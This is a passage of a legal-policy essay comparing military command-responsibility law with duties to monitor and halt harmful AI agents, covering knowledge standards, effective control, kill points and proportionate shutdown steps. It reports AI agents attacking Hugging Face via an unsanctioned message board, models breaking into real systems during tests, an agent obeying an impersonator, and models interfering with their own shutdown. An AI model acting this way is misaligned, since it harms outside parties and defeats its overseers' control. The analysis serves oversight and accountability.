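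Later cases dealt with how alarming the information has to be and what it has to be about. Pavle Strugar commanded forces that shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik. His trial judges thought he could be liable only if he had notice of a strong risk of unlawful shelling. In 2008 the appeal judges said this was too strict, and that information alarming enough to justify further inquiry was sufficient. In Milorad Krnojelac's case, the appeal judges held that a superior who knows about beatings doesn't necessarily have reason to know about torture. He also needs some information, which can be general, suggesting that his men are beating people for one of the purposes that make it torture.

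The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda, in the case of Ignace Bagilishema, also distinguished information about the general situation from information suggesting that one's own subordinates might commit crimes. Anyone who runs an AI agent knows that agents sometimes go badly wrong, which is information about the general situation. A report that their own agent tried to pay an unknown supplier last week is like information about a subordinate.

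### Should have known

The Rome Statute holds military commanders to a stricter standard than the Yugoslavia tribunal did. Article 28(a) makes them liable if they knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes. As written, this covers a commander who had no information about the crimes, if a competent commander would have obtained some.

*"Reason to know"* disputes that the two formulas differ. It argues that a commander should have known of a crime whenever he had reason to know of it, and that he had reason to know when ordinary supervision produces information that would alert a reasonable person. This is sensible as a proposal, but hard to square with the Blaškić appeal, where the judges refused to punish a failure to find out.

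The United States Congress used both phrases in section 950q of title 10 of the US Code, which covers a superior commander who "knew, had reason to know, or should have known" of a subordinate's crimes (GovInfo). The commander must also have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish those responsible (Justia). Listing the phrases separately suggests that Congress thought they differed, or at least didn't want to leave a gap.

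This law applies in military commissions, the special courts that try foreign enemy fighters but not American soldiers. *"Reason to know" in the international law of command responsibility* reports that courts in ordinary American military cases have frequently required actual knowledge, and it lists several scholars who consider that requirement incompatible with international law. It is awkward that an American captain can be acquitted on a defence of ignorance that might fail for an enemy commander.

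Lawyers often call the should-have-known standard the Yamashita standard, after General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War, though his case decided less than the name suggests. An American military commission sentenced him to death, and he took his case to the US Supreme Court. According to ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*, a set of Red Cross teaching extracts, he was charged with failing in his duty to control his troops, "permitting them to commit brutal atrocities". Prosecutors listed 123 items, one of which alleged the killing or mistreatment of more than 25,000 civilians in a single province.

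In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority to try Yamashita. It held that the law of war requires a commander to take appropriate measures within his power to control his troops, and that he can be personally responsible when he doesn't. The majority wrote, "We do not weigh the evidence," and didn't say whether Yamashita had to know of the atrocities or whether it was enough that he should have known. The commission had no direct evidence that he knew. *"Reason to know"* explains that it attributed knowledge to him because the crimes were so open, systematic and close to where he was. Supporters of an actual-knowledge test can read that as circumstantial proof that he knew, while supporters of a looser test can point to the commission's emphasis on duties that would have led him to discover the crimes.

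Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his army, and had then charged him with "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". His objection is strong where someone else has destroyed the defendant's means of finding out what was happening. It would hardly help a company that could have monitored its agent but chose not to in order to save money.

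Strict liability, which makes knowledge irrelevant, is at the far end of the range. Lippman thinks a Union court applied it in 1865 to Henry Wirz, the Confederate officer who ran the overcrowded prison camp at Andersonville and was hanged. Wirz is an imperfect example, because the court also convicted him of direct acts of cruelty. He also knew how bad the camp was, having written to protest about the bread and the lack of shoes. His defence was that he had no power to change it. In Čelebići, the judges denied that command responsibility is strict liability, since prosecutors must prove that the commander knew or had reason to know.

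### The payments example under each test

The payments agent loses $2,000 a minute until 10:00, and cutting it off takes two minutes. The avoidable loss is therefore $2,000 for each minute between the earliest stop the test requires and 10:00. The table assumes that nobody opened the alert before 09:30.

| Test | When the duty to halt begins | Earliest stop | Loss attributed to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
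| Actual knowledge (Medina standard) | 09:30 | 09:32 | $56,000 |
| Conscious disregard (Rome Statute, civilian superiors) | 09:30 | 09:32 | $56,000 |
| Reason to know (Protocol I, Čelebići) | 09:10 | 09:12 | $96,000 |
| Should have known (Rome Statute, military commanders; section 950q) | 09:10 or earlier | 09:12 or earlier | $96,000 or more |
| Strict liability | Knowledge is irrelevant | Not applicable | $120,000 |

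The $96,000 figure is based on the harsh assumption that somebody should have read the alert and understood it at once. If a reasonable engineer would have spent ten minutes checking whether the invoices were forged, the figure falls to $76,000.

The "reason to know" and "should have known" standards lead to the same result here only because the company had an alert. Suppose a competent company would have set its alert to fire at 09:03. Under the "should have known" standard, the payments should then have stopped at 09:05, and the avoidable loss is $110,000. The loss stays at $96,000 under the "reason to know" standard in Čelebići, because the company had no alert to read before 09:10.

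These calculations also assume that a defendant is responsible only for harm that a timely halt would have prevented. Howard's instruction required that link between the failure and the deaths. In the Blaškić appeal, the ICTY declined to require prosecutors to prove causation in every case. A court deciding on compensation would normally require that proof.

### What a company knows

Medina was an individual, but a company can know things only through the people who work for it, so the law needs rules to decide whose knowledge counts. Under the general American rule, the law treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, if it is relevant to their duties. When the engineer understands the alert at 09:30, the company legally knows too, even if no director hears about it until midday.

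Before 09:30, nobody has read the alert, so it gives nobody actual knowledge. But the company has reason to know, at least if the alert went to someone whose job was to read it. The reports to List were like this, since his subordinates wrote them for him and sent them to his headquarters. The case is weaker if the alert landed in a mailbox with five thousand others, although the company presumably chose to have it sent there.

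An agent's log is a harder case, because it automatically records everything the agent does and the company has it from the first forged invoice onwards. The better answer is that the information must be alarming enough to prompt an inquiry. Čelebići could be read literally to mean that the information was available at 09:00, but nearly everything an agent does leaves a trace in a log, so on that reading the test would come close to strict liability. A line recording that the agent paid a supplier $2,000 isn't alarming when the agent's job is to pay suppliers. Forty lines recording such payments to a supplier nobody has heard of might be, once someone or something has picked them out.

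Increasingly, a second AI model monitors the agent and flags possible harm. The rule that attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer doesn't obviously cover this monitor, because it isn't a person. Its output is better treated as information, like the ringing of a smoke alarm. How informative a flag is depends on how often the monitor is wrong.

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 tasks a day, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90 of the harmful tasks and 1% of the harmless ones, or 999, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are correct. An employee who has read only one of these flags doesn't know that an agent is doing harm, and would probably be wrong to believe it. Still, a one-in-twelve chance of serious harm is a good reason to investigate, and that chance may be enough to meet the test in Strugar's case. Under the Medina standard, the employee has to investigate first, and has a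 duty to halt the agent only if they find that it is doing harm.

The facts may also be split between people. One employee notices that the agent is paying invoices unusually fast, and another notices an unfamiliar supplier in the accounts, but neither knows that the invoices are forged. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to file legally required reports of large cash withdrawals. A federal appeals court upheld a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. Other courts have been wary of this idea because combining what several innocent employees knew can attribute to a company a guilty state of mind that none of them had.

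Adding up what different people knew can't work for individuals, whatever its merits for companies. Nobody proposed to convict Medina on what his radio operator knew. The Medina standard can apply to an engineer or a manager personally only if that person knew of the harm.

### Two sets of tests and a lawsuit

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, not working for a customer. OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it, so it apparently had no actual knowledge while it could still have halted them. The Medina standard would therefore impose no liability. The question of what OpenAI should have done once it knew hardly arises, because the attack was already over.

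The looser tests are less favorable to OpenAI. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If records of this were available to OpenAI at the time, it may well have had reason to know. The company had also set the agents to practise hacking, which is similar to the tribunal's example of a commander who knows that his men are violent. The should-have-known standard would also cover whatever competent supervision of such a test would have revealed. California's suit against OpenAI over the attack alleges inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026), a claim that doesn't depend on what anyone knew at the time.

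The number of agents involved shouldn't be taken as evidence that someone knew, because 700 agents can act together without any human hearing of it. When 700 soldiers take part in a crime, some of them talk, others object, and it becomes hard to believe that their general heard nothing. The inference that the commission drew against Yamashita from the scale of the atrocities is therefore much weaker for agents, and prosecutors would need evidence of what particular people saw.

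Anthropic, another developer, had a different problem. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These too were evaluations, not customer deployments. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An employee could have watched every step of such a break-in without knowing that anything was wrong, because the models were supposed to break into systems during the test. To recognize the problem, the employee would have needed to know that these systems belonged to someone outside the test.

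The Krnojelac judgment, which fits this case well, requires information about whatever turns the lesser wrong into the greater one. Here, that was the fact that the target was real. Medina's defence was similar, since he knew about the shooting but said he did not know who was being shot. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. If that evidence was in records that staff could read, the company arguably had reason to know. That would not mean any employee did know, because a model's output is not an employee's belief.

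In the Gavalas case, a wrongful-death suit over ordinary use of Google's Gemini chatbot, the plaintiffs allege that Google flagged the user's account 38 times without cutting it off. If that is true, it is hard to say that Google had no information. But whether anyone at Google had actual knowledge depends mainly on whether a person read the flags and what the flags contained. A flag might concern what the user typed or what the chatbot replied, and it might point to a danger to life or a minor rule violation. The 38 flags may also not be independent warnings, because a monitor that misclassifies one kind of conversation will misclassify it every time.

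In the case of Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura, two Bosnian army officers, the appeal judges held that a superior who knows of past crimes and leaves them unpunished may have reason to know of later ones, depending on the circumstances, but does not automatically. By the same reasoning, a company that has investigated several flags on an account has a poor excuse for ignoring the next one if it found real danger, and a somewhat better excuse if it found nothing.

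### Rewarding ignorance

One objection to an actual-knowledge test is that it rewards people for not looking. Suppose the company in the payments example had never installed an alert, learned of the forgeries from its bank at 11:00, and cut off the agent by 11:02. It would have lost $244,000, about twice as much as in the original example, but the Medina standard would find no fault because it halted the agent as soon as it knew. In the original example, the company had an alert but waited half an hour to act on it, and the standard holds it at fault for $56,000.

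The doctrine of wilful blindness doesn't solve this problem. It would apply to a company that switched the alert off to stay ignorant, if anyone could prove that motive, but not to a company that never thought about alerts, because the doctrine requires deliberate avoidance.

Supporters of the reason-to-know test tend to overlook that it depends on what information was available, so a company can reduce its exposure by keeping fewer logs. An actual-knowledge test gives the company a reason not to read the logs it has. Only the should-have-known standard removes both incentives, because it is based on what proper supervision would have revealed, however poorly the company actually supervised the agent.

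Defenders of the actual-knowledge test reply that a looser test punishes people who did nothing wrong themselves. Eckhardt's version of this argument is weak when applied to a commander who ignores his reports, but stronger when applied to an engineer responsible for thousands of agents. After a disaster, investigators can find the one alert that mattered and show that it was clear, but the engineer saw or missed it among a thousand others. Jurors who know the outcome will find it difficult to judge what a reasonable person would have noticed, and their judgment may send the engineer to prison. The appeal judges in Bagilishema's case were cautious for a different reason. They advised trial courts not to describe command responsibility in terms of negligence, because the word was likely to cause confusion.

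Both sides are partly right, and they are mostly talking about different defendants. The reply is about punishing individuals, and requiring actual knowledge, including wilful blindness, seems about right for that. The objection is mainly about organisations, which decide how much to spend on monitoring and can't go to prison. Making a company pay for harm it should have noticed involves no comparable injustice, and civil courts do it routinely.

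In 1971, the Army treated a commander's duty to stay informed separately from his guilt for killings by his troops. The prosecution brief in Medina's case, which Famous Trials reproduces, quotes the rule that a commander "keeps informed on the situation at all times". But the prosecutors didn't claim that breaking this rule made Medina guilty of homicide. An operator of AI agents could likewise have a duty to monitor them, with its own penalties, and a separate duty to halt them that begins when somebody knows they are causing harm. Without the duty to monitor, the duty to halt would fall mainly on companies that already monitor their agents.

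## Who is able to stop a running agent

Someone can be legally responsible for letting a harm continue only if they were able to stop it. Lawyers call this ability effective control, which means actual power to prevent or stop what somebody else is doing, rather than a title or rank. In the Čelebići case, the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić because he ran the prison camp in practice. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated local forces, because he had no command over the camp.

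Medina had effective control by almost any measure. He had a radio that reached his platoons, and his soldiers obeyed when he ordered a cease-fire. However, he told the polygraph examiner that he felt he had lost control of his men for about an hour that morning. He could have built a defence of inability on that, but it is hard to reconcile with how readily they stopped. If the prosecution was right about what he knew, one person had the knowledge, authority and means to stop the killing.

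Often one company trains the model, another runs the AI agent, and a third owns the servers. The employee who notices the damage may have no power over the model, the agent, or the servers.

### How an agent acts

The payments agent works in a loop. The operator's program sends the model text containing instructions, a new invoice and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to pay a supplier $2,000. The program carries out the request using a credential (a password or digital key to the company's account), adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model.

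*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes working agents in more detail. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging services, stored memory and other tools. Each agent ran around the clock on its own rented virtual machine, with an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

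Ending the conversation may not stop an OpenClaw agent, because by default OpenClaw prompts the model every thirty minutes to check a to-do list, and it can run other tasks at fixed times. The agents could also edit the files that held their instructions, which makes a written instruction to stop a weak safeguard. However, the scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people started most of what the agents did.

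An agent may stop when told to, but it may also obey the wrong person. Perez relates that one of these agents shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests, so a halt should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Cancelling the agent's credential avoids both problems, as long as the agent can't restore it.

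### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent. He doesn't claim that the list is complete.

| Where | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | The model issues no new requests | Requests it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Operator | The agent loses a tool, such as the payment account | The program, which may retry or use another tool |
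| The server running the program | Operator or cloud company | The program stops | The model, and any copy of the program that someone starts elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Developer | The model stops answering | The program, with requests already issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The agent loses computing power | Work on processors outside their control |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment stops | Anything running elsewhere |

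Cutting the power may corrupt records that investigators need, and it affects everyone else who uses the equipment. Control through the processors is mostly a proposal. Engineers have suggested chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorization. Export controls don't switch off a chip that is already running. When a developer supplies its model over the internet, stopping the model's output has much the same effect on the customer as stopping the developer's servers from answering.

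None of the six halts reverses a payment that has already gone through. Perez stresses that no single one stops the whole system. This is correct, but it makes effective control sound rarer than it is, because the duty is to stop the harm. Medina only had to make Charlie Company stop killing people, not disband it. All the forged invoices in the payments example go through one account, so whoever can cancel that account's credential can end the losses in two minutes. The program may keep running and the model may keep requesting payments, but no more money leaves the account.

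An agent that can do the same damage in several ways can continue after one of them is blocked. If it can spend from both a bank account and a company credit card, an engineer who controls only the bank account can stop only part of the harm. The engineer still has a reason to act, since even Medina's prosecutor claimed only that Medina could have saved some of the victims.

The developer could also stop the payments agent by refusing requests from its program. But a request to pay a forged invoice may look to the developer like a request to pay a real one, so the developer may not know that the agent is causing harm until the operator calls. A developer that ignored the call would be in a much worse position than one that never received it.

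A developer may also be unable to stop a model for some users without stopping it for everyone. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

In the attack on Hugging Face the following month, OpenAI had most of the means of halting its agents but didn't know about the attack. Hugging Face knew about it but had no control over the agents. The attack also revealed a place to intervene that isn't among Perez's six. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not alter. Closing that channel would have made it harder for them to coordinate, though each agent would have kept running.

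When control is spread across many companies, people may have to rely on goodwill. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Someone who can only ask others for help does not have effective control, although asking may still be right.

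### Models that anyone can download

A developer loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights, the numbers set in training that make the model work. Anyone with suitable computers can then download and run the model. Shapira and colleagues ran four of their six agents on one such model, Kimi K2.5, and the other two on a closed model, Claude Opus.

If the payments company ran a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer would have no account to close or server to switch off, and might not even know the company existed. The developer could withdraw the model from its website, which would prevent some future downloads, or tell the company that its licence had ended, but neither step would stop the copy already running.

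Somebody can still halt an agent built on a downloaded model, though not the developer. An operator that runs the model and the program on its own machines controls both, along with the credentials, so it is closer to Medina's position than an operator that buys access from a developer. If the operator rents the model from a hosting company instead, the host has roughly the power that the developer would otherwise have.

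Stopping an agent is difficult when its operator wants the harm to continue. If the model is closed, the developer can cut off the operator's access. If the operator runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, the remaining options are to rely on the services the agent connects to, such as a bank that can freeze an account, or on a court order and the police.

### Incidents in which nobody stopped the system

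Perez's study of 1,213 AI incidents gives some idea of how often the means to stop a system were missing. Perez left out another 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents without seeing each other's answers.

The models' task was to identify what stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez finalized the rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the whole collection, and decided the disputed cases about agentic systems himself. "Agentic" here covers self-driving cars and patrol robots as well as software agents.

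| | All incidents | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 38 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 47 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 | 5 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 | 30 |
| Total | 1,213 | 120 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, although a stop was possible in 632 of them. Perez classified no case as impossible to stop even in principle. Of the 241 systems that did stop, only 32 did so through a built-in technical cutoff. A company, platform, court or government agency intervened in the rest.

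Among the agentic incidents Perez covers, an unused stop was more common than missing technology. Perez reports that about 32% of the 120 systems were stopped, which leaves 82. No stop was available in 35 of these, and in 30 of the 35 the technology was missing. In the other 47, a stop was available and nobody used it, which is the situation a duty to halt is meant to address. Perez's conclusion that agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop therefore applies to the 35 incidents without a stop, but not to agentic incidents as a whole.

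In some cases, the missing technology was a better way to detect danger in time, rather than an off switch. Perez's examples include a Tesla that drove under a white lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from the bright sky, and a security robot that collided with a small child in a shopping mall. The Medina standard would not have helped in either case, since nobody knew about the danger and then failed to act. Of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, which is too few to say much about agents that pay invoices or write software.

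The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents. They often disagreed on whether a stop was available but unused or absent altogether, and split this way on 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. For example, if an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one model might reasonably classify the stop as available and the other might code it as absent because nobody could require it. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were hard or important, and changed the classification in five.

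Another reason for caution about the 506 cases with missing authority is that Perez's rules automatically include deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms, on the reasoning that victims mainly lack a legal right to have the material removed. Someone who thinks the main gap is reliable filtering technology would move many of these cases to another group. This affects the agentic column much less, since it has only five cases of missing authority.

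The study doesn't record whether the person who could have used an available stop knew of the harm, so the 47 unused stops are only possible breaches of a duty to halt. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, before most companies ran software agents.

### The engineer on call

Within a company, the first person to understand what an agent is doing is often a fairly junior engineer who is on call to answer alerts. An actual-knowledge test tends to single out this engineer, because senior managers don't usually read alerts. But an engineer who knows about a problem may still lack the password needed to stop the agent, or permission to use it.

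*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses well-known accidents with automated systems, and the news coverage of them, to describe how people may wrongly blame someone who had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the technological system is protected "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, puts it. Perez cites legal scholars who call such a person a "liability sponge" and warn that designers have reasons to keep a human in the process even if that person can't do anything effective.

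The ability element of the Medina standard should protect an engineer who has no way to halt the agent. It doesn't protect an engineer who knows of the harm, has the password and is free to use it. Elish's argument doesn't excuse that engineer either, because it concerns people with limited control. The case is harder when an engineer has the password but needs a manager's approval to use it.

Suppose the engineer in the payments example phones a manager at 09:30, and the manager understands the problem at 09:35 but doesn't approve the stop until 09:58. If the manager had approved it at 09:35, the payments would have stopped at 09:37, so the manager's hesitation accounts for 23 minutes, or $46,000. The other $10,000 of the $56,000 avoidable loss comes from the five minutes it took to consult the manager. The engineer did what the company's rules required, so it makes more sense to attribute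 that $10,000 to the company, which could have let the engineer act alone.

The engineer was able to stop the payments, but access to a switch doesn't by itself make a subordinate a commander. The principle of effective control looks past formal rank mainly to prevent people who are really in charge from escaping responsibility because they lack a title. Hugh Thompson intervened at My Lai without a commander's authority, but it would be harsh to prosecute an engineer for not doing the same, especially when they might lose their job if they guessed wrong.

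An engineer who knows the manager is unreachable has a weaker excuse for waiting, and so does a company that never named a substitute. Ordinary company and criminal law determines whether directors or other officers are personally liable for such arrangements.

### Recommending a shutdown and ordering one

California's rules for oil refineries address the problem that an employee who sees a danger may not have the authority to stop the plant. The rules followed an August 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, near San Francisco. The fire endangered 19 workers and led more than 15,000 residents to seek medical attention, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015).

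Chevron's procedure for such a leak was to shut the unit down and then look for the cause, the safety magazine ISHN reported. Instead, managers, engineers and technicians tried to find the leak while the unit was running, hoping to clamp the pipe. Firefighters pulled off the insulation to help them, and probably punctured something with a pole in the process. Workers already had the right to stop an operation they thought unsafe, but surveys showed they were reluctant to use it, according to the East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond*.

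The rule that took effect in 2017, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, requires refineries to have procedures that guarantee three kinds of authority:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit.
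- The qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

The "operator" is a trained employee, not the company. The refinery must document recommendations and shutdowns, let employees report hazards anonymously, and answer written reports within thirty days. The amendments proposed in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025) would not change this division of authority. A California Legislature analysis of SB 966 lists the same three kinds of authority, with a deadline of April 2027.

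A company running AI agents could copy much of this. Anyone who noticed a problem could recommend a halt in writing, and a named person on each shift could order one without asking a manager. The written record would protect whoever made the recommendation. It would also be useful in a later dispute, because a recommendation received at 09:31 is good evidence of what the person in charge knew then.

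Refineries restrict the power to order a shutdown partly because stopping a chemical process abruptly can be dangerous. Suspending one payment credential for an hour is usually much less risky, so a company could reasonably let any engineer do that while reserving a full shutdown for someone more senior. Access was broader still at Davis station, where anyone could press the escalator's stop button.

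Dividing authority in this way works only if whoever raises the alarm gets a response. Perez describes a similar arrangement on modern British trains. A passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but nobody told them it had worked. Seeing no response and unable to open the doors, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

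The Chevron fire suggests a further weakness, which is that a new procedure doesn't remove the pressure to keep running. The workers were held back more by reluctance to use their formal authority than by a lack of it. In the Chemical Safety Board's view, the company encouraged units to keep running despite hazardous leaks. The California rule does at least require refineries to assess whether their bonus schemes discourage people from reporting hazards. A software company that rewards its engineers for keeping services online might want to do the same.

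### Giving up the means to stop

Suppose the payments company had deleted the only account that could cancel the agent's credential a month earlier, to save on licence fees. The engineer understands the alert at 09:30 but can do nothing, and the payments continue until the bank freezes the account at 11:00. The company loses $240,000, twice as much as in the original example. But nobody has breached the Medina standard if it covers only what people could do once they knew about the harm.

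A company that gives up its means of control after learning of the harm has no real defence. For example, deleting the account at 09:31 would itself be a wrongful failure to act, and possibly something worse. The case is harder when the company gave up control before anything had gone wrong.

New York's highest court faced this problem in *People v. Decina* (1956). A driver who knew he was subject to epileptic seizures had one at the wheel, and his car killed four children. He couldn't control the car at the moment of the crash, but the court held that prosecutors could charge him over his earlier decision to drive, alone and knowing the risk. By the same reasoning, the payments company would be at fault for running an agent it knew it could not stop.

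Looking at the earlier decision to delete the account puts the blame on whoever deleted it or approved the deletion, and lets a court ask whether they had a good reason. This is better than pretending that the company could have halted the agent at 09:30, which would make a helpless engineer look like someone who chose to do nothing. Justice Murphy's objection in Yamashita's case would help a company that lost its means of control in a cyberattack, but not one that discarded them.

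The drawback is that someone has to prove the earlier decision was careless, which may be hard if many companies do the same thing. Perez therefore proposes a separate legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent, which would apply to each party that controls a point where the agent can be halted. The payments company could then truthfully say that it was unable to halt its agent, but it would be admitting that it broke this separate duty.

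Developers that publish their model weights are the hardest case for this proposal. They give up control in advance, often for respectable reasons, such as letting researchers study a model or letting customers keep their data on their own machines. A duty to keep control of every copy would in effect ban publishing weights. A narrower duty could apply only to whoever runs the model, who can still stop it. The developer would still be answerable for whether it was careless to publish the model, given what it knew about the model's dangers and how little it could do afterwards.

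## Which steps are enough, and when stopping does more harm

An operator who knows that an agent is doing harm, and is able to stop it, still has to choose how. The Medina jury hardly had to consider which steps were "necessary and reasonable", because the prosecution accused Medina of doing nothing. Most operators of AI agents will have done something, such as phoning a manager, opening a support ticket or changing a setting, and any dispute will be about whether that was enough.

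### The inquiries of Jean-Pierre Bemba

The International Criminal Court (ICC, 2018) examined the phrase in its appeal judgment on Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led an armed movement called the MLC. In October 2002 Bemba sent troops to the neighbouring Central African Republic to support its president. Over the next four and a half months, some of them murdered, raped and robbed civilians. In 2016 the trial judges convicted him as their commander and later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

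Bemba responded to reports of the crimes. In the first days of the operation he set up an inquiry that led to a court-martial. He met the country's president and the United Nations representative, gave a speech in the country, launched two more fact-finding missions, and wrote to a human rights organisation offering to cooperate. The trial judges found all these measures "limited in mandate, execution, and/or results". The first inquiry did not pursue reports of rape, and only seven soldiers went on trial, for pillaging minor items and small sums. A later commission looked only at pillaging, and all its members were MLC officials. During the last mission, armed MLC soldiers moved among the people being interviewed. The judges concluded that Bemba mainly wanted to protect his movement's image.

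They also said he could have supervised the troops properly, investigated in earnest, given clearer orders, kept the soldiers away from civilians, dismissed offenders and shared information with the local authorities. Above all, he could have brought the troops home. He first considered this in November 2002 but waited until March 2003, and then acted for political reasons.

The appeal judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two. The majority held that a commander does not have to use every measure he can think of. He may weigh benefits and drawbacks, including the effect on his military operations, and "may choose the least disruptive measure" if he can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. The majority also warned against using hindsight to compare the crimes with a list of things the commander might have tried. A court has to identify a concrete step that was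 open to him at the time and a reasonably diligent commander in his position would have taken.

The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) lists seven errors that the majority found in the trial judges' reasoning. For example, the trial judges underestimated how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate in a foreign country, and they ignored Bemba's claim that he wrote to the authorities there about the allegations. They treated his concern for the MLC's reputation as if it made his measures worthless, and they blamed him for other people's failure to carry out his inquiries well. They also measured his response against the whole wave of crimes, although the charges properly covered only one murder, the rape of twenty people and five acts of pillaging.

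Judges Monageng and Hofmański dissented and would have upheld the conviction. They thought the majority had accepted Bemba's account of his difficulties uncritically, since he couldn't point to any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. They also objected that the majority looked at his measures in isolation, without settling how long the crimes went on, what he knew about them or how much control he had.

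Outside critics have also criticised the majority. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* wrote that it "placed the bar quite low". Amnesty International faulted the majority's reasoning about motives and distance, but also saw serious problems in the trial judges' analysis.

The dissenters have the stronger argument against judging each measure in isolation. An inquiry that seems adequate in November seems much less so in January if reports of rape are still arriving. But this criticism doesn't undermine the majority's general guidance. One can agree that a commander may choose the least disruptive measure that will work and still think that Bemba did too little.

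Much of that guidance carries over to AI agents. Anyone who accuses the payments company of doing too little should have to name a step and a time, such as cancelling the agent's credential at 09:30. Stopping the agent still counts if the company does it only to avoid bad headlines. If the engineer cancels the credential in the normal way and the cancellation silently fails, the engineer is not at fault for that, but has to try something else after seeing another payment go out. The dissenters' point matters most here, because the engineer can find out within a minute whether a measure is working, while Bemba had to wait weeks.

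The allowance for remote commanders does not fit AI agents well. Distance made it harder for Bemba to question witnesses, but an engineer can cancel an agent's credential just as quickly from another continent.

### Five steps, from narrow to broad

A halt can be narrow or broad. The table lists five steps for the payments agent. The operator can normally take the first three itself, but the last two usually need the developer.

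| Step | What it does to the payments agent | What else it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one permission | The agent can't pay suppliers it has never paid before | Genuine first payments to new suppliers |
| Freeze payments | No money leaves through the agent | All supplier payments |
| Stop the program | The agent does nothing at all | Its other work, such as matching invoices to orders |
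| Stop the model for one customer | No agent at the company gets answers from the model | Every other use the company makes of that model |
| Stop the service | Nobody gets answers from the model | The work of all the developer's customers |

Under the *Bemba* majority's approach, the engineer may choose the narrowest step that can reasonably be expected to end the harm. The first step is enough if all the forged invoices come from new suppliers, but if some imitate established suppliers, the engineer should freeze payments. The last two steps aren't needed in this example.

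Sometimes a broader step should come first because the narrowest one is slower. Suppose that freezing all payments takes two minutes and costs the company $5,000 in late fees and staff time, while finding and changing the permission for new suppliers takes ten minutes. In the extra eight minutes, another $16,000 would go to the forgers. The engineer should freeze all payments immediately and then restore the safe ones. People told to "use the least disruptive measure" can easily forget this, because they see the disruption but not the money lost while they look for a neater solution.

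### Safe states

Halting something can injure people, which is why escalators have two kinds of stop. Perez explains that the ordinary one, a "glide stop," slows the steps gradually so that riders don't pitch forward. The emergency button stops the steps immediately, which can make people fall.

Chemical plants are much more dangerous to stop. A refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and the running process keeps it in check. If someone cuts the power or closes a valve at the wrong moment, the reaction may run out of control, or the plant may release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order until it reaches a safe state, in which it can remain without doing harm. Engineers work out that state in advance and install sensors that detect when a temperature or pressure crosses a limit, along with valves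 that then close or open automatically. In a common design, a loss of power also moves the plant towards the safe state. Under American law, a court that halts a workplace because of imminent danger must let the operator stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

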